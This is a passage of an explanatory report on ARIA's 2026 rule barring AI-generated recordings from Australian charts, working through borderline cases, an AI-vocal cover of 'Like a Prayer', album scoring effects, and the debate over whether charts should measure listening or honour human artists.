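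### Whether the AI service must be authorised

Several reports said that songs must use authorised AI services to chart in Australia. McNamara wrote that the technology had to be "authorised and lawful", and Mediaweek's *ARIA rules wholly AI generated music ineligible for charts* gave a similar account. McGuirk (2026), in *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts*, reported that eligible music must come from legal AI services. The code contains no such test, and ARIA has promised only to review the question later.

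Music Business Worldwide reports that the 2026 entry criteria for the ARIA Awards, published in June, require any AI tool to be properly authorised and lawful. A singer who added strings from an unlicensed service could therefore reach number one in Australia and still be ineligible for an award.

Clause 7.9 covers recordings whose *creation* may break a law, so it could let ARIA consider the service indirectly. If an Australian court found that a service infringed copyright every time it generated a song, ARIA could exclude songs made with it. But ARIA would need a legal reason, and the lack of a licence from Universal would not be enough by itself.

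### Whether humans must have written the song

McGuirk also quoted ARIA as requiring that "humans wrote the song and performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments". The songwriting requirement is not in the code or in the July label definitions posted on ARIA's site, but it seems to come from ARIA. Interspace Music's *ARIA Starts Excluding AI-Generated Tracks on 31 August* (2026) describes an ARIA guidance table that sorts recordings into AI-generated, AI-assisted and AI in production, with human songwriting as part of the AI-assisted category.

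If a human band records a song that a chatbot wrote, the track doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. It isn't AI-assisted, because humans didn't write the song, but AI didn't generate the recording either. Clause 7.9 refers to the "creative elements" of a release, which could include its words and melody. ARIA could use that phrase to exclude the track, although the label definitions it has adopted would allow it.

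### ARIA's answers on borderline recordings

ARIA's guidance settles some questions the July definitions left open. It allows AI drum machines, short background samples and AI instrument sounds that a person plays, as minor production tools. It also lists voice-to-voice conversion of a human performance as an example of AI-assisted work. By that standard, the original "I Run", in which Suno turned Harrison Walker's singing into a female voice, might count as AI-assisted in Australia. ARIA could still exclude it over the alleged infringement.

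But in the same guidance, ARIA expects humans to make AI-assisted recordings "almost entirely", with AI used only "in a minor way". The industry label is less strict, requiring only that humans "substantially" make the recording. Changing a lead singer's voice is hard to call a minor use of AI, so the guidance could support either decision on "I Run". A track made about two-thirds by humans may have too much AI to count as AI-assisted but too little to count as AI-generated.

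### Applying the rule to the cover

The cover is ineligible because ARIA excludes recordings with an AI-generated lead vocal, and the song's credits list AI vocals. The reported songwriting requirement doesn't rule it out, since people wrote "Like a Prayer" in the 1980s. Fawaz could try to show that a person sang the lead vocal before AI changed it, but he isn't known to have claimed this.

The drums are harder to classify because ARIA permits AI drum machines but not an AI-generated "key instrumental performance", and drums are central to a house track. Even if Fawaz replaced the vocal with a human singer's, ARIA might still object to the drums. A version with human performances in place of the AI parts could enter the charts as a new recording, but without the earlier version's chart history.

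The rule took effect a week after the chart that ranked the cover fourth among Australian acts. ARIA doesn't comment on individual assessments, so it would not have announced the cover's removal, and the public can't tell how many other songs it has removed. The cover's earlier peak positions probably stand, because ARIA applies the criteria to charts dated 31 August or later.

Removing the cover from the 24 August chart would have moved 16 songs up a place. Companies owned by the major labels released at least seven of them, and independents released at least three. Some people are suspicious of the rule because competitors gain in this way, although independent musicians would gain too.

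ARIA judges albums track by track, so the cover also stops counting towards Fawaz's 14-track debut album. The album may lose little as a result. Before adding up an album's streams, ARIA reduces the points of its two most-streamed tracks to the average of the next eight, so that an album can't chart highly on one hit alone. If "Like a Prayer" had 10,000 points in a week and the other 13 tracks had 100 each, the album would get 100 units from streams with or without the hit. The effect would be much larger if ARIA found that most of the album was AI-generated.

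### Measuring listening or honouring artists

Excluding "Like a Prayer" makes ARIA's charts less accurate about what Australians listen to, although their purpose under the first clause of the code is to report this accurately. In late August, the chart for Australian acts listed the cover among the most popular songs, but under the new rule it would leave the cover out even if people played it just as much.

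ARIA replies that the charts are for celebrating and recording the consumption of *human* music. IFPI defends the conditions similarly. On this view, popularity still decides the order, and the new rule only decides which recordings compete. ARIA allows a person to use a synthesiser or Auto-Tune, but does not allow a performance with no human in it.

ARIA's existing chart rules give the argument some support. The main Singles chart normally drops a song two years after it first enters the top 100, however many people still play it, and ARIA never counts plays by logged-out YouTube users. But ARIA tracks the older songs in separate "On Replay" charts, and it has no equivalent for AI-generated songs. A separate AI chart would show how those songs are performing without ranking them against human performers, although it would also give them publicity that ARIA doesn't want them to have.

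ARIA weakens its case by also saying that a chart position "has never been an endorsement". If that is true, ranking an AI-generated song would not celebrate it, and ARIA would need another reason to leave it out. ARIA does argue that AI recordings take chart places from Australian artists who are already struggling for attention. Interspace Music puts local artists' share of Australian streams at only 9.5%. But Fawaz is an Australian artist too, so in this case the rule protects some local musicians while disadvantaging another.

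In July, Jenke (2026), in *The Creation Of AI-Generated Music Isn't The Biggest Problem*, complained that the public didn't appear to care whether a hit was AI-made. Herd told BIGSOUND that the response to the new rule had been overwhelmingly positive. Both could be right, because the people who comment on a chart rule may not be the ones who hear the song on the radio. Most people in Deezer's latest survey thought fully AI-generated tracks didn't belong in the charts, but someone can think that about a song and still enjoy it.

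Musicians also have mixed feelings about the technology. Alexis Weaver, a composer who teaches at the Sydney Conservatorium of Music, called ARIA's decision a "wonderful step forward", but added that AI tools are hard to avoid and that artists can use them while still making the main creative choices. Jenke doubts that anyone can measure where assistance ends, asking how a song that is 75% AI differs from one that is 74%. ARIA avoids percentages by focusing on the lead vocal and key instruments, but it concedes that assessments will get harder before they get easier.

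ARIA responds to the charge that the rule is anti-competitive by saying that it published the standard, applied it to everyone from the same date and set up a disputes process. This response addresses complaints about favouritism better than complaints about who wrote the standard. ARIA also points out that independent labels and artists have representatives on the board that makes the final decisions.

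ARIA acknowledges that chart eligibility does not affect royalties, radio play or what streaming services offer. Barnett (2026) objects in *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* that streaming platforms have kept AI-generated tracks and will still profit from them. Because the rule applies only to the charts, it does little to protect musicians' incomes, but it also does limited harm to listeners and to artists whom ARIA wrongly excludes.

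Herd has urged radio stations to adopt similar rules. Stations could do more than ARIA to limit a song like this one, because they made it the most-played in the country while it was still well outside the top 50 of ARIA's main chart.
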